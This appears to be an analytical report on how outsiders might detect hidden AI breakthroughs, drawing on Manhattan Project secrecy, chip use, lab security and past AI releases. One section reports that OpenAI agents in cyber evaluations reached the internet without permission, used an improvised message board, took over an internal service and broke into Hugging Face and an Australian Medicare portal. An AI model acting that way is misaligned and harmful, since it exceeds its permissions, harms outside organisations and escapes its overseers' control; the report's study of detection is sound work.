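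A growing developer could avoid the cut. If its stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would gain 100,000 in less than six weeks, and it could give all of them to research without reducing its service to customers. Outsiders would have to notice that the service had not improved for a few weeks, which could happen for many reasons. Demand also varies over the day, so a developer can run experiments on chips that are idle when customers need fewer of them.

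Usage limits are usually a sign of popularity. In March 2025 OpenAI restricted image generation in ChatGPT days after launching it, because its chips could not keep up with demand. That July Anthropic announced weekly limits on Claude, citing subscribers who ran its coding tool day and night. Neither decision gave analysts good grounds to suspect secret research.

Prices are even harder to interpret, because a hidden advance could raise or lower them. Moving chips to research leaves fewer to serve customers, which could raise prices. An algorithm that made models cheaper to run could lower them. Competition also lowers prices, and a developer with enough money from investors may sell below cost for years.

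A developer might delay a product because it wants the chips, or even the model, for itself, but often the product isn't good enough. Meta postponed the largest of its Llama 4 models in 2025, reportedly because its engineers were struggling to improve it.

These signs would be more informative if an analyst compared developers. One company might restrict its service for several months while its chip deliveries continued and its customer numbers stayed flat. If rivals using the same kinds of chips were expanding their services at the same time, neither growing demand nor a general chip shortage would explain the restriction well. The company would probably have moved computing power to internal work, though that work might still be the routine training of its next model. A home government could ask for records of how the company had divided its chips and what it had run on them.

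## Interpreting security measures and restricted access

Developers protect what they consider valuable, and outsiders can sometimes see the protection without seeing what is behind it. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, notes that even knowing a secret exists gives some information about what it might be. According to the U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943*, the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, therefore had to hide its existence as well as its results. The guards and warnings to editors that kept information in also revealed that there was information to find.

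### The investigation of "Deadline"

On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, director of the US Office of Censorship, asked 13,000 newspapers and every American radio station to avoid mentioning atomic energy, the military use of cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles) or nine substances including uranium. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017) reproduces his note. Anyone who saw it would have learned which subjects the government thought sensitive. Some of the substances, such as rhenium and ytterbium, had little to do with the bomb and may have been decoys.

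Price's office had overlooked fiction. The March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction* contained "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about an agent who has to destroy an enemy bomb made of uranium-235. The magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, had explained the physics in letters to Cartmill, who copied the explanations almost word for word. *Death dust, 1941* (Wellerstein, 2014) finds little truth in the story's details, apart from the widely known idea that separated uranium-235 could make a bomb.

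The Army reacted quickly. According to Berger's *The Astounding Investigation* (1984), a counter-intelligence agent questioned Campbell in New York on 8 March, and by 10 March a Manhattan Project officer had asked the project's Berkeley office to investigate Cartmill. Agents recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and had his postman ask him about the story. They also interviewed an engineer and a writer who had recently had lunch with Campbell, and both said the story contained only public information. An officer at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, still objected to having so much of that information in one convenient place. The Army sent Campbell a stern letter telling him to comply with the censorship note.

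The investigators also worried, according to Lobner's *Deadline*, that such stories might help the project's own workers understand what they were building. Wellerstein guesses that only about 1% of the workers knew before Hiroshima.

A German agent who heard about the investigation could have learned more from it than from the story, but still would not have learned how important the secret was. Investigators had earlier looked into a 1942 story in the same magazine because it seemed to describe secret submarine technology. So a visit from the Army suggested that a writer had touched on something secret, but that could have been a bomb or naval equipment.

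### Campbell's argument about silence

Campbell later claimed to have won the argument with the censors. In August 1945 he told *The New Yorker* that his magazine had regularly featured atomic bombs for years, that suddenly leaving them out would have looked suspicious, and that the Army had agreed. *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, a message-board discussion, quotes the interview. The fan magazine *Scientifictionist* (1946) repeated the claim the following April.

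Both accounts appeared after the bomb had made Campbell look prophetic, and both probably came from him. The New York Review of Science Fiction's history mentions no surviving reply from him to the Army's letter. It also reports that no more atomic war stories appeared over the next year, so if the Army did agree with Campbell, he doesn't seem to have taken advantage of it.

His reasoning was still sound. Because the magazine regularly published atomic stories, a foreign reader could have noticed a change. But the reader would also have had to consider whether the change came from Campbell's shortage of stories of every kind, since Robert Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and L. Sprague de Camp had gone to work for the Navy and mostly stopped writing fiction.

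Americans did notice the wider silence about fission. In July 1941, nine months before Flerov wrote to Stalin, Campbell pointed out in the popular magazine *Pic* that American scientists had stopped talking about it. He was confident that the government was actively pursuing atomic power, though it had not yet decided to build a bomb. A month later, the president of the National Association of Science Writers complained in *The New York Times* about censorship of news on uranium-235. The novelist Albert Leffingwell then used the complaint in *The Last Secret*, a thriller in which a physicist tells the hero that the government has shut down news of a new explosive.

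Some attempts at suppression revealed more than the material they targeted. In July 1945 the War Department objected to a story by Philip Wylie about Nazis with atomic bombs. A note dated 3 July in the files of Wylie's literary agent adds that "President Conant of Harvard is working on something similar." James Conant was one of the scientists directing the American bomb effort, so an official had apparently disclosed it to a literary agent two weeks before the first test.

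Security around a site could attract attention too. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship* describes an article by the reporter John Raper in *The Cleveland Press*, about a year and a half before Hiroshima. Raper named Los Alamos, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director and remarked on how carefully the Army guarded it.

Officials sometimes decided it was safer to do nothing. When a cyclotron appeared in the *Superman* comic strip in April 1945, Lieutenant Colonel John Lansdale advised that the strip posed no great danger, since it would make people take the machine less seriously. After the war, the US Atomic Energy Commission usually answered questions about private articles with "no comment". Shapin explains that censoring an article would have confirmed that it contained secrets, while approving it would have seemed to confirm that it was accurate. "No comment" conceals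 an article's accuracy only if officials give the same answer about accurate and inaccurate articles, so that the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### What outsiders could see at an AI developer

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a scale devised by researchers at RAND, which runs from SL1, which protects a model against amateur hackers, to SL5, which protects it against the most capable state intelligence services. The highest level might require buildings with thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection and areas where staff can't carry phones. A developer could hardly build all of this without outsiders noticing, but they would notice some measures much earlier than others.

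| Measure | Who could see it, and how soon | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter compartments and vetting | Staff at once; outsiders through leaks, perhaps months later | Spying, or leaks to the press |
| Recruitment of security staff | Anyone who reads job advertisements, before the new staff arrive | Growth, new regulations |
| Secure sites | Builders and planning officials before construction; satellites during it | Military customers, fear of theft |
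| Travel limits on staff | Staff at once; foreign colleagues when people miss conferences | Fear of recruitment or arrest abroad |
| Government guards or contracts | Neighbours see guards at once; public contract records may take months and omit secret work | The government is an ordinary customer |
| Release only to selected users | Those users at once; everyone else when the developer or a user talks | Fear of misuse, regulation, scarce chips, publicity |

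A home government would learn of several of these measures early, because it grants security clearances and signs the contracts.

The choice of security measure can also suggest what a developer is protecting. Compartments protect ideas, which a rival could use without obtaining the model. Isolated computers protect the model's weights from theft. Restrictions on customers may protect against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the developer's model. Measures against distillation usually concern a model that customers can already use, so new compartments are more relevant to a search for a hidden algorithm.

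### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) mentions stricter vetting of staff and controls on sensitive information. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that OpenAI had introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. Futurism reported that the company had also strengthened physical security at its data centres.

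The explanations at the time were theft and distillation. OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using its models to develop a rival one, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI had been improving its security since 2024 and sped up after that release. Fear of theft explains the fingerprint readers much better than distillation does, because fingerprint readers can't stop a customer from copying a model's answers. Publicity may also have been a motive, since the story presented OpenAI's technology as valuable enough for a foreign rival to steal.

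None of this required a secret breakthrough. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that frontier developers attract spies because their ordinary work is valuable (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). An analyst who saw only the general tightening of security at OpenAI would have had little reason to suspect a hidden breakthrough.

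While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who had permission to know about it, a practice OpenAI called "information tenting". The restriction applied to an important advance, but the *Financial Times* described the practice about ten months after OpenAI had released the model. An intelligence service with a source inside the company might have learned of the restriction in time, but someone relying on this newspaper report would have had no warning.

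When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger safeguards under its own safety policy, including filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tighter protection of the model's weights. The company had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but said it could no longer rule this out. The announcement was therefore evidence of a possible increase in dangerous capability. However, customers could use the model the same day, so there was no secret left to infer from outside indicators. The policy was enough to explain the timing, though the safeguards also protected the company against theft and supported its reputation for caution.

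### The Astra pause

On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI confirmed that level for the model's cyber capabilities on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, giving the public a little under four weeks' notice.

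The pause alone would have been ambiguous. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems a few weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to tighten its controls before regulators or courts forced it to. It may also have feared that someone would steal the model, or wanted publicity, since a warning that a model may be dangerously capable also advertises it. The statement about Astra's capability was much more informative than the pause, but it came from OpenAI itself.

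Without an announcement, an outsider might have noticed that some Astra researchers had less to do, or that OpenAI was hiring security engineers. The outsider could not have told from either observation whether the cause was a dangerous new capability or just a break-in.

### A Chinese model known only by rumour

A Chinese developer may face a similar decision with less public explanation. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, presents three scenarios in which a Chinese developer builds a model comparable to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed the White House. The scenarios use a fictional model, GLM 6, from the real company Z.ai.

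In the first scenario, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model, and specialists discover only afterwards how good it is at finding software flaws. In the second, ministries and important state companies get access first so they can repair their systems. Trusted private companies follow, and the public eventually gets a weakened version. In the third, the government keeps the full model for itself and outsiders hear only rumours.

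Four members of ChinaTalk's staff estimated the odds.

| Staff member | Open release | Staged release | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The average estimate for a secret model is about 23%, but one person's estimate accounts for half of it. Irene bases hers partly on China's history of hiding strategic projects, including cities built for its defence industry. She also thinks a secret model would be easy to hide among the many ordinary AI systems companies train and run. Jordan doubts that the government would take over completely, because he thinks its earlier crackdown on technology companies taught Xi Jinping that the state can't reliably produce breakthroughs itself. Aqib points out that Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight Chinese model, had just come out with no sign of close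 official scrutiny.

These are guesses about one future decision, so they can't serve as a base rate for hidden gains. The scenarios are more useful as a guide to what an analyst might see. A staged release and a secret model would look alike at first, since in both cases the government would have the model and the public would not. An analyst could tell them apart only if the government later widened access. Z.ai could also release a weakened GLM 6 in either case, so a public version would not show which one had happened.

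A rumour would also be weak evidence, because many people already expect China to build such a model, and rumours of one could easily circulate whether or not it existed. In ChinaTalk's fictional secret scenario, details of the government's agreement with Z.ai leak to Reuters, but nobody can prove that the model is exceptional until cyber-attacks increase. Meanwhile, other developers have given up computing power to Z.ai, and its researchers on government work have surrendered their passports. A real rumour would deserve more attention if Z.ai's rivals lost access to chips just as a group of Z.ai researchers stopped travelling.

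### Changes tied to one project

The scope of a security measure, such as a travel limit, can help outsiders judge the reason for it. A government might stop all its leading AI researchers from going abroad because it fears that foreign companies will hire them. That rule would apply to researchers whether or not they knew an important secret. If a single team stopped travelling while the rest of the company still attended conferences, a general fear of recruitment would be a less convincing explanation.

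Restricted release works the same way. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. A restriction on GLM 6 would reveal almost nothing about it if regulators restricted every such model, but would be worth investigating if they still allowed the release of similar ones.

Some invented figures show the size of the difference. Suppose that in a given year 80% of developers with a hidden gain visibly tighten their security across the company, and so do 60% of those without one, because all of them fear spies. Then

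likelihood ratio = 0.8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.3,

and a 10% probability of a hidden gain rises only to about 13%. Now suppose outsiders see new restrictions on a single project in 50% of cases with a hidden gain and 10% of cases without one. Then

likelihood ratio = 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5,

and the probability rises from 10% to about 36%.

The second result depends on the developer's usual practice, since some developers may put every major model in its own compartment. Restrictions are also more informative if they begin after a promising internal test than after a theft at a rival company, though outsiders will rarely know when the test took place.

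### Why weak security proves little

With the same figures, seeing no restrictions on a single project is only modest evidence against a hidden gain. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, which lowers the probability of a hidden gain from 10% to about 6%.

Security often improves more slowly than technology. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told the House committee that American counter-intelligence had fallen far behind. A full government background check can take months or years. AI Frontiers reports that, by some measures, almost half of top AI researchers are originally from China, which could make many of these checks impossible to complete. Some engineers would also join a competitor rather than move to a remote guarded site. A developer might therefore accept poor security for a while to avoid losing the people who made the advance.

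Leaks don't show that a project is unimportant. The Atomic Heritage Foundation reports that Manhattan Project investigators looked into more than 1,500 leaks and cases of loose talk after September 1943. The project still succeeded, although Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed some of its secrets to the Soviet Union.

Good security may also be hard to see. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that even SL5 would not require a whole company to work in a secure facility, because most staff don't need direct access to the full weights of a frontier model. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could put the strictest controls on one small group and leave the rest of its offices as they were.

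## Detecting a hidden system by its effects

A developer can hide its guards and spread out its chip orders, but people elsewhere may notice what a working system does. Missing papers, unusual hiring and new data centres are signs of an attempt, which may fail. Germany's uranium project left several such signs but never produced a bomb. Airborne debris from a nuclear explosion, by contrast, shows that a bomb worked.

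When an observed effect is the evidence for a hidden system, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that something already known would have caused the effect anyway. In AI, the known causes are skilled people and publicly available models. If that probability is close to zero, one good observation can settle whether a hidden system exists.

### The Soviet test of August 1949

The Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought this could happen in mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably happen in mid-1953.

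The United States found out quickly because it had not relied on the forecast. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed in 1947 for a way to detect foreign tests, and that September General Dwight Eisenhower gave the job to the Air Force. The Air Force practised on American tests in the Pacific in 1948. Instruments for sound waves and ground tremors did poorly at long range, but aircraft could collect radioactive dust from very far away. Weather planes then began carrying filter papers on routine flights near the Soviet Union, and technicians measured each paper after landing. A reading above 50 counts a minute triggered an alert.

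On 3 September a B-29 flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that gave 85 counts a minute, and a second filter from the same flight gave 153. This was the system's 112th alert. The Air Force had attributed the other 111 to natural causes such as volcanoes and ordinary variation in background radiation, so an alert by itself was very weak evidence of a bomb. But a false alarm required only some laboratory work and perhaps another flight, so the Air Force could set a low threshold.

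More flights brought back much more radioactive samples, and chemists at a private company, Tracerlab, worked out their age. Fission produces a mixture of radioactive elements that decay at different, known rates. If one element decays quickly and another hardly decays at all over the same period, then

age = half-life of the first element × log₂(original ratio ÷ measured ratio),

where the ratio is the amount of the first element divided by the amount of the second. With a half-life of three days, a ratio that has fallen to a quarter of its original value gives an age of six days. A bomb makes all these elements at the same instant, so every pair gives the same age. A reactor makes them over weeks or months, so different pairs give different ages. This mattered because some officials, including the defense secretary, Louis Johnson, wondered whether a Soviet reactor had blown up.

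On 19 September, a panel of scientists under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, reviewed the results and agreed with the Air Force that a bomb had exploded over Asia between 26 and 29 August. The next day, the CIA issued an estimate that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, apparently because the analysts who wrote it did not know about the filters. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

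### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack, and when

AI has no equivalent of fission debris. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
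| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation and advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took it offline |
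| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, but did not know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, but it saw no connection with Hugging Face |
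| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and concluded that they were the likely attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the attack, even with a log of more than 17,000 events. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack came mainly from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing OpenAI model that was also involved. Outsiders might never have heard of the research model without the attack, since OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release it.

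Stolen credentials, rather than the attacker's skill, connected the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack by 16 July, so a home government with access to the same records might have questioned OpenAI before OpenAI made the connection itself. A foreign government had only the public disclosure, which did not mention OpenAI.

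OpenAI had the best early evidence almost eight weeks before it made the connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier weeks therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

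Another case went unrecognised for much longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI system entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government, which could not count on American reporting duties, learned of the intrusion and its source only when OpenAI told it in September. Hugging Face, by contrast, knew within days that someone had broken into its systems, but not who.

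### Attributing an unexplained cyber operation

An investigator without matching credentials has to judge from the operation itself. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasted the July attack, which an agent system carried out from start to finish, with earlier ones in which AI wrote code or phishing messages or automated single tasks. This was good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of a hidden model, because a criminal group could also build an agent system around a publicly available model.

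Some invented figures illustrate the problem. Suppose investigators study 200 automated attacks in a year, and hidden models carried out two of them. Half of the attacks by hidden models exploit several previously unknown flaws within a few days, and so do 2% of the others. The likelihood ratio is very high, at 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25, but the odds that a hidden model was responsible rise only from 1:99 to 25:99. An attack that fits this pattern still has about an 80% chance of having come from another source.

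A better test is to build a copy of the affected systems and see whether known models can do the same thing. One failed attempt proves little. If a known model succeeds in 1% of attempts, then

P(at least one success in 500 attempts) = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

An attacker with a known model and enough money for 500 attempts would very probably have succeeded too. So investigators need to estimate both how hard the task was and how much computing power the attacker used. They should also ask human specialists how long the work would take them, since a well-funded team could have prepared for months before an attack that lasted a weekend.

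### A sudden rise in software flaws

Models that can break into computers can also find the software flaws that make break-ins possible, and the software's makers sometimes learn of these flaws before the public learns of the models. On 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents had exploited. JFrog would have had little reason to infer a hidden model from this report, because large customers often report flaws.

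Several such reports would be more interesting, depending on who sends them. When a developer releases a model that is good at finding flaws, many unconnected people begin to report them, and some report the same ones. If one company suddenly reports dozens of serious flaws in old, well-studied software and nobody else finds them, a private model becomes a more plausible explanation, as does a new team of excellent researchers. Investigators could run public models on the same version of the software to see whether they find the same flaws.

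A government that wanted to reserve a model for hacking would not report the flaws the model found. It might still repair its own systems, as in ChinaTalk's staged-release scenario. A foreign intelligence service might then notice a rush of unexplained repairs. The repairs would suggest that someone had found the flaws, but a spy or an ordinary security audit, rather than a model, could have found them.

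### Unidentified models on public test sites

Developers sometimes test new models in public under false names. A strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared in late April 2024 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. OpenAI released GPT-4o about two weeks later and confirmed that it had tested a version on the site under a similar name. In April 2025 a model called Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. It was an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which came out less than two weeks later.

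Analysts can identify the developer of such a model by comparing it with known models. Useful clues are how it splits unusual words into fragments, the date of the latest events it can describe, and its habits of phrasing. Asking the model who made it is unreliable, because models are trained partly on text that other models wrote and may give a rival's name. To find out whether the model is more capable, analysts need problems whose answers can't have been in its training data.

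Even correctly identifying an unidentified model on a public website gives only a short warning, because developers usually post such models just before release. A company that wanted to hide a breakthrough would have no reason to post the model there, so the absence of unidentified models is almost no evidence against a hidden one.

### Mathematical results from an unreleased model

Unsolved mathematical problems are a good test of capability because a correct proof is hard to produce by luck. Finding one also doesn't need much hardware. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 and said the average result had taken the computing equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Even if that average applies to each manuscript, the total is a little over 2,000 hours, which would be far too little to notice in a data centre's electricity use.

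The manuscripts followed several earlier announcements. In May, OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the disproof to an unreleased model. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Later that month, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the company claimed that a model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training.

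The October release covered 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the success rate was roughly 9%. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science.

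Checking of OpenAI's mathematical results is far from complete. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction on which two other papers depended. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported on 29 November that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the papers to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worried about the majority without a Lean proof. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that an independent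 advisory group had confirmed the results, but International Business Times says the group has not endorsed them.

A Lean proof doesn't remove every doubt. Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

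An analyst also has to establish that the model did the work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been studying Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, and Scientific American (2026) notes that the origins of an AI system's mathematical ideas are very hard to trace. OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly every October paper from a single prompt, but it has not published the prompts. Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model to repeat the results.

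Some apparent discoveries are already in the literature. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed or suggested that GPT-5 had solved open problems. The Decoder reported that it had only found existing solutions. A later result from Astra was new, but Scientific American found that its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. A model that can reliably find and combine such ideas is still very useful to a researcher, so this was evidence of capability, though of a less surprising kind.

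Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 problems that had no known solution as of August 2026. They help to separate discovery from recall, because a model whose training data end before then cannot have learned an answer. If an unknown author solved several of them, an analyst could give the same problems to every public model, with the same tools, and see how many each one solves.

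These mathematical results became public because OpenAI chose to publish them, so strictly they are not outside indicators. A developer that kept its model secret would probably keep the proofs secret too, or let its staff publish a few under their own names. An analyst could look for someone who suddenly solved hard problems in several distant fields without having worked in them before, but that person could have had help from secret human collaborators rather than a model.

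Publicity also gives a developer a reason to exaggerate. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private while they examined it. They released it about a month later, but their assessments of some of the material were still very incomplete, according to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a hostile blog post that called the claim a publicity stunt. A foreign analyst who raised an alarm in October would have been relying almost entirely on OpenAI's word.

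### Certainty after the event

Effects tend to give more certainty than signs of construction, but less warning time. The first report of calcium from Bitterfeld came 32 months before the Soviet test but could not show when the project would succeed. The filters proved that the project had succeeded, but only after the Soviet Union had a working bomb.

An AI model can produce effects before its developer releases or even finishes it, so those effects sometimes appear early enough to be useful to outsiders. But the delay between a model gaining a capability and outsiders learning of it is longer than it looks. OpenAI gave its model the Erdős problem only two weeks before announcing the result, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, but the model may have been capable of solving it for some time. OpenAI named its models eight days after the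 Hugging Face attack ended, but its agents had been getting around their restrictions since May.

If a developer uses a model only to speed up its own research, outsiders might see no effect until the developer releases a much stronger successor, and by then most of the warning time could be gone.

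## Testing the indicators on AI advances that later became public

Past AI advances give some idea of how much warning outsiders have had. For each advance, an analyst needs to know when the developer first had the capability, when outsiders first had evidence of it, and when the developer announced it. The five advances examined here are GPT-4, OpenAI's first reasoning models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, the OpenAI model that did well in a mathematics contest in July 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview.

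### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of training to August 2022, seven months before OpenAI announced the model on 14 March 2023. OpenAI kept improving the model during those months, but the August version probably already had most of the gain over its predecessor. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, ran on an older model, so anyone who used it to judge OpenAI's progress was one model generation behind.

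Many people outside OpenAI knew about GPT-4 before its release. More than 50 experts had given early feedback, and Microsoft was building a product on the model. On 1 February 2023 the news site Semafor reported that Microsoft would put GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. Six days later Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, which it said used a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT. In March it confirmed that the model was GPT-4. The public had about six weeks' warning from the press and five weeks to test the model before OpenAI announced it.

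Rumours were much less reliable. A popular one gave GPT-4 100 trillion weights, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed it in January 2023.

Training GPT-4 also left a physical trace, but outsiders could not have interpreted it at the time. The Associated Press reported in September 2023 that Microsoft's data centres near Des Moines, Iowa, where OpenAI trained the model, had taken about 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022, the month before training ended. That was 6% of the local district's supply. The water company had the figure all along, but summer heat could have explained high water use, since data centres need more cooling in hot weather. An analyst would have had to know already that OpenAI was training in Iowa to connect the figure to its work.

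### From Q* to o1

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within days. On 22 November Reuters reported that several researchers had earlier written to the board about a powerful discovery. The report linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve maths problems at primary-school level. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. A week later, Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", which nearly confirmed that something had leaked.

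In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and aimed at better reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, on 12 September. The first leak had come almost ten months before that release, the longest warning in any of the five cases. It is unclear when OpenAI first had the capability, because a method that worked on easy problems in 2023 would not yet have matched o1.

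The Q* reports were right that OpenAI had found something important, but an analyst had little reason to believe them. They said Q* could solve primary-school maths problems, and GPT-4 could already solve most of those, scoring 92% on a standard test. Q* mattered because of how far the method would improve with more computing power, which an analyst could not determine from the reports.

One public sign was almost as informative as the leak. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had built AI systems that play poker and the board game Diplomacy, announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote that he would try to make the methods behind those systems general. He added that such a model might take a thousand times longer to answer, but that people would accept the delay for a new cancer drug. His announcement fairly described the idea behind o1, which was released 14 months later. But Brown was describing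 an aim, and a new hire's aims are very weak evidence that the company has achieved them.

The American government didn't have to rely on these indicators. The Washington Times (2025) reports that before the release, OpenAI told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors.

### DeepSeek published its work and still surprised Washington

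DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. Both belong to the investor Liang Wenfeng. It hid very little, as a list of what it made public shows:

- February 2024: a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced GRPO, a cheaper kind of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training compares the attempts with one another, so there is no need for a second large model to judge them. DeepSeek later used it to train R1.
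- May 2024: the V2 model, with its weights and a detailed paper. V2 was so cheap to use that larger Chinese companies cut their own prices.
- August 2024: a paper describing a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.
- 20 November 2024: R1-Lite-Preview, a reasoning model that anyone could try online. DeepSeek claimed that it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests.
- 26 December 2024: the weights of V3 and a long technical report.
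- 20 January 2025: the weights of R1 and a paper on its training.

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. The V3 report had been public for 32 days and R1-Lite-Preview for 68. Many Americans had overlooked this published work, unlike Flerov, who had noticed even the absence of papers.

The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* notes that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American AI developers professed surprise. What the intelligence agencies knew is mostly secret. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, but that was not an intelligence assessment. The article infers that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. That doesn't follow, because an agency may have written a good warning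 that no senior official read.

DeepSeek had described its methods in papers and specialists were following it, so a lack of secret information can't have been the main problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about the company several times, and in November 2024 SemiAnalysis's founder claimed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's recent Hopper chips, which DeepSeek never confirmed. The same month, ChinaTalk published a translated interview in which Liang said that the American ban on advanced chips was his problem and that money never had been. If there was a failure of collection, it was too little contact with people who had already read the papers. The Cipher Brief says American intelligence staff face heavy bureaucracy before they may approach American companies, because their agencies treat such contact as collecting foreign intelligence.

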